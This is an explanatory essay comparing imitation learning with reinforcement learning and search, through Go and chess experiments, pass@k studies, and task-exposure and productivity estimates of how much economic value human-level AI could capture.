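# How much economic value human-level imitative AI can capture, and how much needs superhuman systems

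## What imitative AI is, and what counts as needing more than human ability

Imitative AI gets its abilities mainly from learning to predict and reproduce what people have written or done. In principle, it can take over work that people already do well, such as drafting a routine contract, answering a customer's question or writing ordinary software. Other methods let a system try many actions and keep the ones that score best, which can produce results that no person has ever demonstrated. The difference matters economically because employers already pay enormous sums for ordinary competent work, while the price of results beyond human reach is much harder to guess. It also matters for safety, because several researchers consider systems that select actions for their long-run results more dangerous than imitative ones.

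### Imitation, reinforcement learning and search

In imitation learning, a program learns from records of an expert's behaviour. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), each record usually pairs a situation with the action the expert took in it. The program then approximates the rule that leads the expert from situation to action. For a language model, the situation is a stretch of text and the action is the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word).

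Given the contract text "The law that governs this agreement is the law of", a language model assigns a probability to every word that might follow, perhaps 20% to "England" and less to "Germany" or "Singapore". If the human author wrote "England", the training procedure computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. The penalty is about 1.6 at 20% and would be about 0.2 at 80%. The procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "England" more probable in that context. Cohen and Hutter call this step a gradient update in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Developers repeat it on a vast scale. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model's training text exceeds 10 trillion tokens, and experienced professionals also created examples of real knowledge work for it. To write,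 the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each word in each context. So if one lawyer in ten leaves out a notice period, a faithful imitator leaves it out one time in ten. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation learning generally isn't meant to produce better solutions than the expert's, though some variants add ways to do so. Because an imitator learns patterns, it can still handle a new contract if the structure resembles that of others. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the people it imitates, and its only advantages over them are speed and consistency. For example, a model that always chose the most common wording would include the notice period every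 time.

Reinforcement learning replaces the human example with a score. In the version now common for language models, as Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, lay it out, the model produces answers to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each answer a number, and an adjustment makes the high-scoring answers more likely in future. Nobody needs to have written the winning answer beforehand. The scoring can be mechanical: *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, gives the examples of comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution and running a set of tests on a piece of code, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The quantity to maximise is then

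average score − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones and β sets how heavily that movement counts. The second term keeps the language fluent, and it also ties the result to the imitative model from which training began.

A small experiment by Clay and colleagues shows how much the starting point matters. They rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. A smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned it, because it almost never produced the quotation and so was rarely rewarded. With partial credit for near misses, models could learn behaviour they had shown almost no sign of before.

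Search beyond human examples means generating many candidate answers or strategies and keeping those that score best. It can happen during training, as in reinforcement learning, or when the finished model is used. If a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of a thousand, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 63% for a thousand attempts and over 99% for five thousand. A program that checks proofs can then pick out a valid one. Generating more candidates helps only when a person or program can tell good answers from bad ones with little effort.

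### A dividing line, not a product

The leading models of 2026 combine these methods. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September model, credits work on pre-training (the stage of learning to predict text), reinforcement learning and alignment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists reinforcement learning alongside a large pre-training collection of web documents, code, images, audio and video. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes every cutting-edge language model as a reinforcement learner that training keeps close to a purely predictive base. How much of the models' ability comes from each stage is disputed.

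These mixed systems already exceed people in parts of mathematics. For more than a decade, mathematicians could prove only that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186, according to OpenAI. The model also improved a term that had stood unchanged for over 80 years in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes.

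Purely imitative AI is therefore a hypothetical category, not a description of the leading products on sale. It still helps separate value that needs only existing human abilities from value that needs more, but the separation is inexact because imitation may not capture everything people can do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that many demanding tasks may rest on intuition and planning that leave little trace in what people visibly do. An imitator could then fall short of an ordinary professional in some jobs, and a developer might need reinforcement learning merely to reach competence. So a system can be imitative in how it got its abilities without being human-level in how well it does the work.

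### Four ways to beat a contract lawyer

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." (quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*). A machine can outperform a worker in this sense by costing less, working faster, running in many copies, or producing better results.

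A system is human-level at a task if it does the task about as well as a competent professional, even if it is faster, cheaper and available in many copies. It is superhuman only if it produces results that no person or ordinary team could produce, whatever the speed or cost.

Suppose a lawyer takes five hours to review a supply contract of about fifty pages and costs $100 an hour, or $500 a contract. These are invented round figures, but the AI prices are real. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a review uses 200,000 input tokens, enough to go through the contract several times, and 20,000 output tokens, the computing costs $2.40. Using the AI alone would save more than 99%.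 If a lawyer spends an hour checking the result, as most clients with real money at stake would want, the saving is about 80%.

Speed is a separate advantage, and sometimes the larger one. A buyer who must sign by tomorrow gets little from a cheap review that arrives after the deadline. OpenAI sells a fast mode of GPT-6 Astra that runs up to twice as fast at twice the price. AI work can still take time. In OpenAI's simulations of multistep computer tasks, the same model took roughly 40 minutes per task, down from roughly 75 for its predecessor.

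If the client bought a company with 2,000 such contracts, one lawyer would need 10,000 hours, or about five working years, to handle them. With enough computing capacity, 2,000 copies of the model could finish in the time one contract takes, for a computing bill of $4,800. The 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives acting at great scale and speed as an example of an ability that an AI trained on human behaviour might have and the people it imitates lack. Checking the work would still take one lawyer a full year at an hour per contract, unless the client accepted a check of only a sample.

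None of this is superhuman. A law firm with enough staff could produce the same 2,000 reviews, and a second lawyer checking the first one's work would catch most of the slips that a machine avoids by not getting tired. Better results in the strict sense would mean, for example, a contract structure that prevents disputes an excellent legal team with unlimited time would have failed to foresee. Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, praised GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's announcement for approaching legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does". A customer's testimonial on a seller's page is little evidence of quality, but even this praise only compares the model to a good human lawyer.

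Contract law also shows why superhuman results may come later in some fields than in others. A checker can accept or reject a proof within minutes or days, but a dispute that tests a contract clause may take ten years to arise, and most clauses are never disputed. A system that learns from scores therefore has very few to learn from in contract law.

Deciding what counts as superhuman requires judgement. A sensible test is whether a result goes beyond what capable specialists manage with the effort they actually devote to the problem. Mathematicians had worked on prime gaps for years and had reached a bound of 240, so the bound of 186 counts as superhuman. If "no person or ordinary team, whatever the speed or cost" were read literally, almost nothing might count, since mathematicians with another century might have reached 186 unaided.

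### Who ends up with the value

Suppose a legal-services firm can deliver the checked review at a total cost of $100, and the client used to pay $500 for the same work. The value created is the $400 difference. The value captured is what the seller keeps after costs, and the user's benefit is what the client saves. At a price of $300, the firm captures $200 and the client saves $200. If rivals with similar models force the price down to $110, the firm captures $10 and the client saves $390. The value created is $400 in both cases, so the profits of AI companies are a poor measure of the value AI creates.

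The sum overstates the gain until the lawyer finds other work worth $100 an hour for the four hours saved, because part of the client's gain is the lawyer's loss. It also leaves out the value that human-level work adds through reviews that nobody bought before. A small shop that would pay $200 for a review, but never $500, gains $90 when the price falls to $110.

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. The wage bill is everything employers pay for labour. Imagine a country that spends $1,000 billion a year producing goods and services worth the same amount, with a wage bill of $600 billion. Suppose the tasks AI can do at human level account for $120 billion of those wages. Those tasks make up 20% of the wage bill but only 12% of total cost, which is their cost share. If AI halves their cost, after paying for computing and checking, the country saves $60 billion, or 6% of its production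 costs.

Total factor productivity growth is output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. If the country puts the $60 billion of freed resources to equally good use, it gets roughly 6% more output from the same inputs, so total factor productivity rises by about 6%. As a rule of thumb, the gain equals the tasks' share of total costs times the proportional saving on them. Even completely free AI would save at most $120 billion on these tasks as firms now organise them. This calculation leaves out new products and faster research, and much of the disagreement about AI's economic value is about how large those gains are.

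### Two questions

The contract example suggests that a great deal of the value of automating labour and research could lie within human-level competence, since lower cost, higher speed and many copies need no ability that lawyers lack. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a February 2026 post on artificial superintelligence, implies a very different proportion. It describes a "quadrillion-dollar market" for AI that can found new sciences and industries as humanity has done over the centuries. That is ten times its $100 trillion estimate of the present world economy. The post gives no calculation for the quadrillion-dollar figure. It also credits humanity collectively with that kind of invention, so part of this market might belong to human-level systems in very large numbers, if they could sustain such work.

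The other question is whether developers would have more or less reason to build systems by riskier methods after saturation, when human-level AI is cheap and used wherever it is profitable. A superhuman system would then compete with the $110 review instead of the $500 lawyer, and a client would pay extra only for better results. Suppose the cheap review leaves a 1% chance of losing the whole sum at stake, and a superhuman one would halve that chance. The improvement would be worth $50 on a $10,000 contract and $50,000 on a $10 million contract, a hundred times what the lawyer used to charge.

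## Experiments that compare imitation with search

Researchers can see what search adds to imitation by keeping a task the same and changing only how a system learns it. Board games gave the first clear results because they have fixed rules, an undisputed winner and large archives of human play.

### Human games and self-play in Go

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles in the board game Go. AlphaGo combined imitation with search. According to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, one neural network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, and reinforcement learning then refined it. A second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, the program searched through possible continuations, using the first network to narrow down the moves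 and the second to judge the positions.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In each position, the network assigned a probability to every move. A search of 1,600 simulated continuations improved these probabilities, and the program used the improved ones to choose its move. After each batch of games, training moved the network's probabilities towards those from the search and its forecast of the winner towards the actual result, so the next search started from a stronger network. DeepMind (2017) reported that Zero began with random play and, after three days of training and 4.9 million games, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

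The 100–0 match does not isolate the effect of self-play, because Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues estimated that two design changes each added roughly 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. They therefore trained a network with Zero's design only to predict expert human moves. This network was stronger than Zero at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

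| Program | What it learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human moves, then reinforcement learning | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human moves, then reinforcement learning | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human data, with Zero's algorithm and design | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Self-play only | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without lookahead | Self-play only | 3,055 |

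Zero's network is more than 2,100 Elo points weaker when it picks moves without searching ahead, so much of the program's strength came from search during play. AlphaGo Master is the closest of these programs to a modern language model, since it started from human data and then improved beyond it. Master lost to Zero 89–11, but its 60–0 record against top professionals online shows that starting from human data had not limited it to human strength.

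### How an imitator can outplay the people it copies

Imitation without any reward can also produce a better player than those in the data, within limits. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of games from the chess site Lichess, leaving out all games by players above a chosen rating. The training data included no board positions or rules. One model trained only on players rated up to 1000, and another trained only on players rated up to 1300, both played at a rating of about 1500 in 300 games against a chess engine.

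This happens because weak players make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and 20% make each of three different blunders. A model that imitates them exactly also plays the best move 40% of the time. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes the model favour its likelier choices, by raising each probability to a power and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. A power of 4 raises the best move's probability to 84%. At the near-zero temperature that gave the 1500 rating, the model almost always plays the most popular move, as if all the players had voted.

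Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, an imitator can't beat the best player in its data if it samples moves with the probabilities it learned. They also traced most of the gain to a small share of positions, where one blunder can decide a game. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass that rating, which they attributed to less varied data. Voting cancels only the errors that differ from person to person, so if most players make the same mistake, a low temperature makes that mistake nearly certain.

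Many people on the same site play better than 1500, so that rating is not superhuman. But the result raises the level we can expect imitation to reach. An AI trained to imitate lawyers' contract reviews could make fewer mistakes than any one of those lawyers, if most of them got each clause right.

### Asking a model many times

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or makes them use their existing ones more reliably. They usually test this by comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a version of it that has also had reinforcement learning. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

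The ranking of two models can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers it to zero on B, because the trained model no longer uses the approach that occasionally worked. Average accuracy in one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, though, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model still solves only A.

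Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when allowed one attempt, but the base models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each was allowed 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

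With so many attempts, a model might guess the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics questions that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Lucky guesses are very unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. Their evidence that the base model was already likely to produce the trained models' reasoning is weaker, because that analysis used only two problems.

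Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. The distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Distillation is a form of imitation, so in this experiment imitation widened the range of problems the model could solve. But the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, gained much of its skill through reinforcement learning. Imitation can therefore spread abilities that a riskier method produced first, and a company selling the copy does not need to repeat that training.

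The finding that solutions were "already in" the base models matters because they needed only hundreds of attempts, or about a thousand, to produce them. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain every correct proof, given an astronomical number of attempts.

### Can better sampling replace reinforcement learning?

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model favour answers to which it already gave high probability, a better way of sampling from the base model might have the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with a method called power sampling, which makes the base model's likely answers even more likely to be drawn. Power sampling does this for whole answers, whereas a low temperature does it separately for each word.

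Suppose a model gives 40% to an answer that starts with "Let" and 30% to each of two answers that start with "So". The first word is then "So" with 60% probability, and sampling at a low temperature that raises each word's probability to the fourth power would pick "So" 84% of the time. Applying the same power to whole answers instead would pick the "Let" answer, the most likely of the three, 61% of the time. In practice, the program writes a draft, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on each version's probability under the base model. It uses no outside score. With the settings Karan and Du used, an answer takes nearly nine times as many tokens as usual.

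On MATH500, a set of competition problems, power sampling raised a small base model's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 78.5%. Power sampling scored higher on a programming test, 57.3% to 53.7%, though the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. Lowering the temperature alone brought the base model to 69.0% on MATH500. This achieved about two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning without extra computation, and power sampling added another 5.8 points.

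Later tests were less favourable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling on three base models whose temperature they had already lowered. On MATH-500 it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, a much harder American competition, it brought no consistent gain. More answers ended in repetition or ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) reports better results from rewriting at the places where the model is least certain of the next word, so the approach may be able to improve on the original sampler. Still, the claim that sampling can replace reinforcement learning looks too strong for hard problems.

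Two other experiments mixed the models instead. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) let a base model write the answer while a trained model determined when to steer it towards a particular kind of step, such as checking a result. They steered the base model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal state. With between 5 and 15 such patterns, the mixture recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gap for distilled models. Random patterns made the base model worse, so the gain depended on the particular patterns used. On MATH500, the largest pair of models recovered 60% of the gap.

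Zhang, Lu and colleagues used a simpler mixture. A base model wrote the text, but wherever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, the program used the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, the base model scored 10.0%, the mixture 18.4% and the trained model 19.3%. In one successful answer, the trained model supplied the word "Wait" after a sum, which led the base model to check whether it had counted some cases twice. But when the researchers inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. The word helped only at the right points, and reinforcement learning had taught the trained model, among other things, to find them.

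These mixtures suggest that the base models could already carry out most of the steps, but they don't show that a base model would have solved the problems alone. In both experiments the program used the trained model throughout, and a few good decisions can change the rest of a solution. The mixture of Zhang, Lu and colleagues also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Even so, a trained model's own pass@k score may understate what it has learned, because part of the loss at high k occurs because its answers are so alike.

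Other researchers think that reinforcement learning can go further. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for presenting training problems in a planned order, and the earlier ProRL project argued for much longer training. After experiments on one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) took the opposite view in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, titling one chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

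Scale may explain part of the disagreement. A model can't learn from a reward it never receives, as Clay and colleagues found with the film quotation. Longer training, easier intermediate problems and partial credit all make a first reward more likely. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and needed millions of games, but it could learn from every game because each one had a winner. The pass@k results come from fairly small models after modest amounts of training, so they are weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

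### What a more reliable answer is worth

These experiments measure performance in Elo points or correct answers to problems whose solutions people already know, not in economic value. Estimating the monetary value of such a gain requires knowing how much it costs to check the output.

Suppose reinforcement learning doubles a model's success rate on a task from 10% to 20%. The user then needs an average of five checks to get a good result, down from ten. This saves five cents if a program does each check for one cent, and $500 if a lawyer does each check for $100. The lawyer's checks would total $500 instead of $1,000, which is the same as the lawyer in the earlier contract example would charge rather than twice as much.

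Reliability on the first attempt is worth most where checking is expensive, as in much professional work. This makes it harder to divide economic value by training method. Even if reinforcement learning adds no new abilities, developers may need it to make a model reliable enough for ordinary human-level jobs.

### Where the abilities come from

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes cites Yue and colleagues, Karan and Du, and Venhoff and colleagues to support the broader claim that language models get their impressive capabilities "almost entirely from imitative learning". On this view, models that depend on imitation will never get far beyond the material people created, and a system that could build whole new sciences would have to choose its ideas and actions by their consequences.

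Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world, and asks whether they would develop new sciences and technologies over the equivalent of thousands of years, as humanity has. Byrnes thinks this is impossible with present models. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep and build on. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up, so they would have to select the ideas that work. Over the centuries, that selection would come to matter more than the original imitation.

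Chess provides a smaller example of the same point. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general relative of AlphaGo Zero. Suppose AlphaZero has trained itself from a rating of 0 to 2500, and an imitator then studies the record of that training. The imitator might learn to play at about 2500, but Byrnes doubts that it could continue improving to 3500, because it would have to reproduce the learning process as well as the play. Similarly, a model that has read the diaries of 1,000 people studying a branch of mathematics for a month might learn the mathematics and the common misunderstandings, but Byrnes doubts it would learn how to make sense of an entirely different subject.

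One critic replied that a good enough imitator would copy the learning too. People invented writing and science, the critic argued, so a system that invents nothing is imitating them badly. The critic added that a future imitator, given the same chess simulator as AlphaZero and about as many practice games, might reach a rating of 3500 without AlphaZero's training procedure. Byrnes replied to a related proposal that an imitator with a separate mechanism for continual learning is no longer purely an imitator. The critic responded that the learning itself could be imitation over longer periods. The experiments above can't settle this disagreement because they test answers to single problems, not months of accumulated learning.

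Another commenter objected that reinforcement learning is a growing part of language model training, so papers from 2025 may soon be out of date. This seems right, and the three papers never strongly supported "almost entirely". Yue and colleagues call for better forms of reinforcement learning that might produce new reasoning, and Venhoff and colleagues needed the trained model's guidance to get their result.

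The mathematical results of 2026 are a harder test for Byrnes's view. The bound on prime gaps that GPT-6 Astra helped to prove was not in any training data, so present systems can go beyond what people have written. The result doesn't refute the sealed-box argument, because mathematicians had already posed the question and built the field around it. It also doesn't show whether imitation or reinforcement learning made the proof possible, since the model was trained with both. A direct test would give the base model behind such a system the same problem, the same amount of compute and the same means of checking proofs. If it reached the same bound, imitation combined with search during use would be enough for at least some superhuman results, without any reinforcement learning.

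## Task-exposure studies: how much of today's work lies within reach

Economists use exposure studies to estimate what share of an economy's work a human-level system could take over. They go through lists of the tasks people do at work and ask whether AI could do each task or greatly speed it up. Laboratory experiments can compare imitation with search on a single problem, but they can't measure this share.

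### From a job description to a percentage

Most exposure studies start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that splits about a thousand occupations into roughly 19,000 tasks. People or language models rate each task. Researchers then average the ratings within each occupation and combine the occupations, giving more weight to those with more workers or higher total wages.

Suppose a paralegal spends 50% of the week drafting documents, 20% searching case law, 20% filing papers in person and 10% meeting clients. If raters consider only the first two tasks exposed, the job's exposure is 50% by number of tasks but 70% by working time. In a workforce of 100 such paralegals earning $60,000 each and 100 gardeners earning $40,000 each, where the gardeners have no exposed tasks, average exposure by working time is 35% when weighted by headcount and 42% when weighted by wages.

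*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later studies follow. Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice. A task counted as directly exposed if ChatGPT alone was enough, and as indirectly exposed if someone would first have to build more software around the model. The study's middle measure of exposure gives indirectly exposed tasks half the weight of directly exposed ones.

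| What counts as exposed | Share of tasks, human raters | Share of tasks, GPT-4 | Workers with over half their tasks exposed (human raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure only | 15% | 14% | 3% |
| Direct, plus half credit for indirect | 31% | 35% | 19% |
| Direct and indirect in full | 47% | 56% | 49% |

On the middle measure, about 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed. The increase from 3% to 49% in the last column comes entirely from counting software that mostly did not exist yet.

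The raters agreed much more about whole occupations than about single tasks. For direct exposure, the human raters and GPT-4 gave the same answer on 81% of tasks. But each marked only about one task in seven as exposed, and two raters marking that many at random would agree about 75% of the time. The published figures imply that the two agreed that a task was exposed in only about 5% of cases. The human raters were the researchers and people who had reviewed model output for OpenAI, so they knew the models better than they knew most of the jobs.

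### How the rules change the count

Researchers still use the 2023 ratings, although the models those raters had in mind are long out of date. In *Who Counts as Exposed*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven openly available models rate 18,796 O\*NET tasks afresh. They told the models to assume a 2026 system that can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software. They also gave the models recent news and research on each task and a description of working conditions, and had them split the task into steps and base the rating on the part that takes most of the time.

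GPT-4 rated 13.5% of the tasks as directly exposed, and six of the seven new models gave a higher figure. Indirect exposure fell from 41% of tasks to between 12% and 24%. The number of exposed workers therefore rises or falls under the new ratings depending on how much weight indirect exposure gets. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, whose occupation has an exposure above one half. The last column adjusts the new ratings to fit recorded use of the chatbot Claude.

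| Credit for indirect exposure | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings | 2026 ratings, adjusted to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give tasks that need software not yet built. The right amount depends on the question, though. It should be small if the question is what today's products can do. Full credit seems more natural under saturation, when firms have had years to build that software, and it would put between 45 and 74 million of about 131 million workers above the threshold.

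The instructions to the raters matter almost as much. Without the background material and the step-by-step procedure, the same seven models put 69 million workers above one half at half credit, compared with 39 million with them. Scores for individual occupations changed even more between the 2023 ratings and the adjusted 2026 index. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

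Counting tasks rather than hours causes another distortion. By the 2023 method, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, including planning treatments, keeping records and referring clients elsewhere. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate that these tasks take up only 16% of working time. They took the frequency of each task from O\*NET's surveys of workers and asked a language model only which of two tasks takes longer. A program then found durations that fit those rankings and add up to a normal working day. Weighting tasks by time lowered exposure in most occupations but raised it in the most exposed ones. In the list of the 25 most exposed occupations, 11 changed, with analytical jobs replacing clerical ones.

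*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) notes the objection that two occupations with the same average exposure may fare differently if the exposed tasks in one of them form a chain or depend on a bottleneck.

### What people already use AI for

Records of actual use offer a check on the raters' estimates. In a 2026 study, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, counted a task as covered if a language model could in theory make it twice as fast and Claude was handling it often enough at work. The study gave automated use full weight and use that assists a person half weight. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical coverage was 94% and actual coverage was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest actual coverage of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had no coverage.

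AI may be able to do work that it is rarely used for. The 2023 raters considered authorising drug refills fully exposed, and Anthropic agrees that a language model could speed it up, but had never observed Claude doing it. Law, habit, missing software or a rival product could each explain such a gap. These gaps are also very common. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) builds an exposure measure from Claude queries, but 85% of tasks had no queries, so it assumes a value of 5% for each of them.

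The check isn't fully independent either, because Anthropic's measure excludes any task that the 2023 raters considered unexposed, so it can't reveal tasks that they wrongly ruled out. People also use AI for tasks without halving the time they take. Mouchel and colleagues found recorded use for many tasks that their own index rates as unexposed, often because a worker uses AI to draft a document as a small part of a larger job. Recorded use is best read as a rough lower bound on what AI can do, and full-credit ratings as a rough upper bound for language models of the period.

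### Acemoglu's four numbers and the reply

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) converts exposure into an estimate of economic growth by multiplying four numbers. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel 2024) uses the same formula but changes three of the numbers. The table shows both calculations step by step for $1,000 of national output.

| Step | Acemoglu | Dollars left | Aghion and Bunel | Dollars left |
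|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output from exposed tasks | 19.9% | $199 | 60% | $600 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | $46 | 50% | $300 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | $26 | 57% | $171 |
| Saving on that labour | 27% | $7 | 40% | $68 |

Saving $7 on every $1,000 raises total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Saving $68 raises it by 6.8%, or 0.68 points a year. Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by combining the lowest and then the highest values they considered reasonable. Their separate estimate, which assumes that AI will match the productivity waves from electricity or computing, is 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

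The exposed share makes the largest difference. Replacing Acemoglu's exposed share with Aghion and Bunel's 60% triples the yearly gain, from 0.07 to 0.21 percentage points. Using their profitable share as well raises it to 0.46, and adding their estimate of labour savings raises it to 0.68.

The largest input, 60%, is also a weak one. It comes from a study that compares AI with the abilities a job requires rather than with its tasks, and it isn't a share of output. Aghion and Bunel assume the share of output would be similar. The two task-based studies they cite give 18.5% and 19.9%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

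But Acemoglu's figure may be too low because of how he read one score. Eloundou and colleagues also sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could complete, and gave the "50 to 90%" category a score of 0.5. According to Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Acemoglu took that score to mean that AI could do exactly half of the task. He counted only tasks of which AI could do more than half, so he excluded the whole category. In his estimate for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Arnon restored the category with a weight of 70%, the middle of its range, and raised the weight of the next category from 75% to 95%. This brought the exposed share of US labour income to 40%. The correction seems right, since it follows the categories as Eloundou and colleagues defined them.

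Acemoglu's estimate of the profitable share comes from a study of computer vision, not language models. The study found that AI would be profitable for US firms in 23% of vision tasks at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel point out that computing gets cheaper. The same study implies that about half of these tasks would be profitable within ten years if computing costs fall by 22% a year, and about 80% if they fall by 50% a year.

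To estimate the labour saving, Acemoglu averaged gains of 14% in customer service and 40% in professional writing. Aghion and Bunel added a programming experiment with a gain of 56% and used a later, higher figure for customer service. Neither average is exactly a cost saving. If an agent answers 25% more customers per hour, the labour cost of each answer falls by 20%, because the same wage covers 1.25 times as many answers. The experiments also tested early assistants, such as ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and the worker stayed in charge throughout.

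### The calculation with current inputs

Arnon's 40% is the best available figure for the exposed share, though it rests on the 2023 ratings. The new ratings by Mouchel and colleagues would probably not lower it much. Before the adjustment to recorded use, they reduce average exposure from 0.18 to 0.13 in the lowest-paid fifth of workers but leave it almost unchanged, at 0.49, in the highest-paid fifth, who count for more in a share of wages.

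For the labour saving, Arnon takes about 25%, the rough average of seven studies of AI assistants. With Aghion and Bunel's 50% for the profitable share and Acemoglu's 57% for labour, the calculation is

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.57 = 2.9% over ten years,

or just under 0.3 percentage points a year. Only the exposed share and labour's share come from data that cover the whole economy. The 50% is an assumption about future prices, and the 25% assumes that a few occupations can stand for all exposed work. If AI is profitable for only 23% of exposed tasks, the gain is 0.13 points a year. If it's profitable for 80% and saves 40% of the labour, a level Arnon expects only after decades, the gain is 0.73.

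Other estimates fall inside this range. *Miracle or Myth*, an OECD paper that also models how industries buy from one another, estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) review this and related work in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* and estimate 0.3 to 0.7 points for the United States. Arnon's own projection is lower, peaking at 0.2 points in 2032, because he starts from the 23% figure and assumes firms adopt AI gradually.

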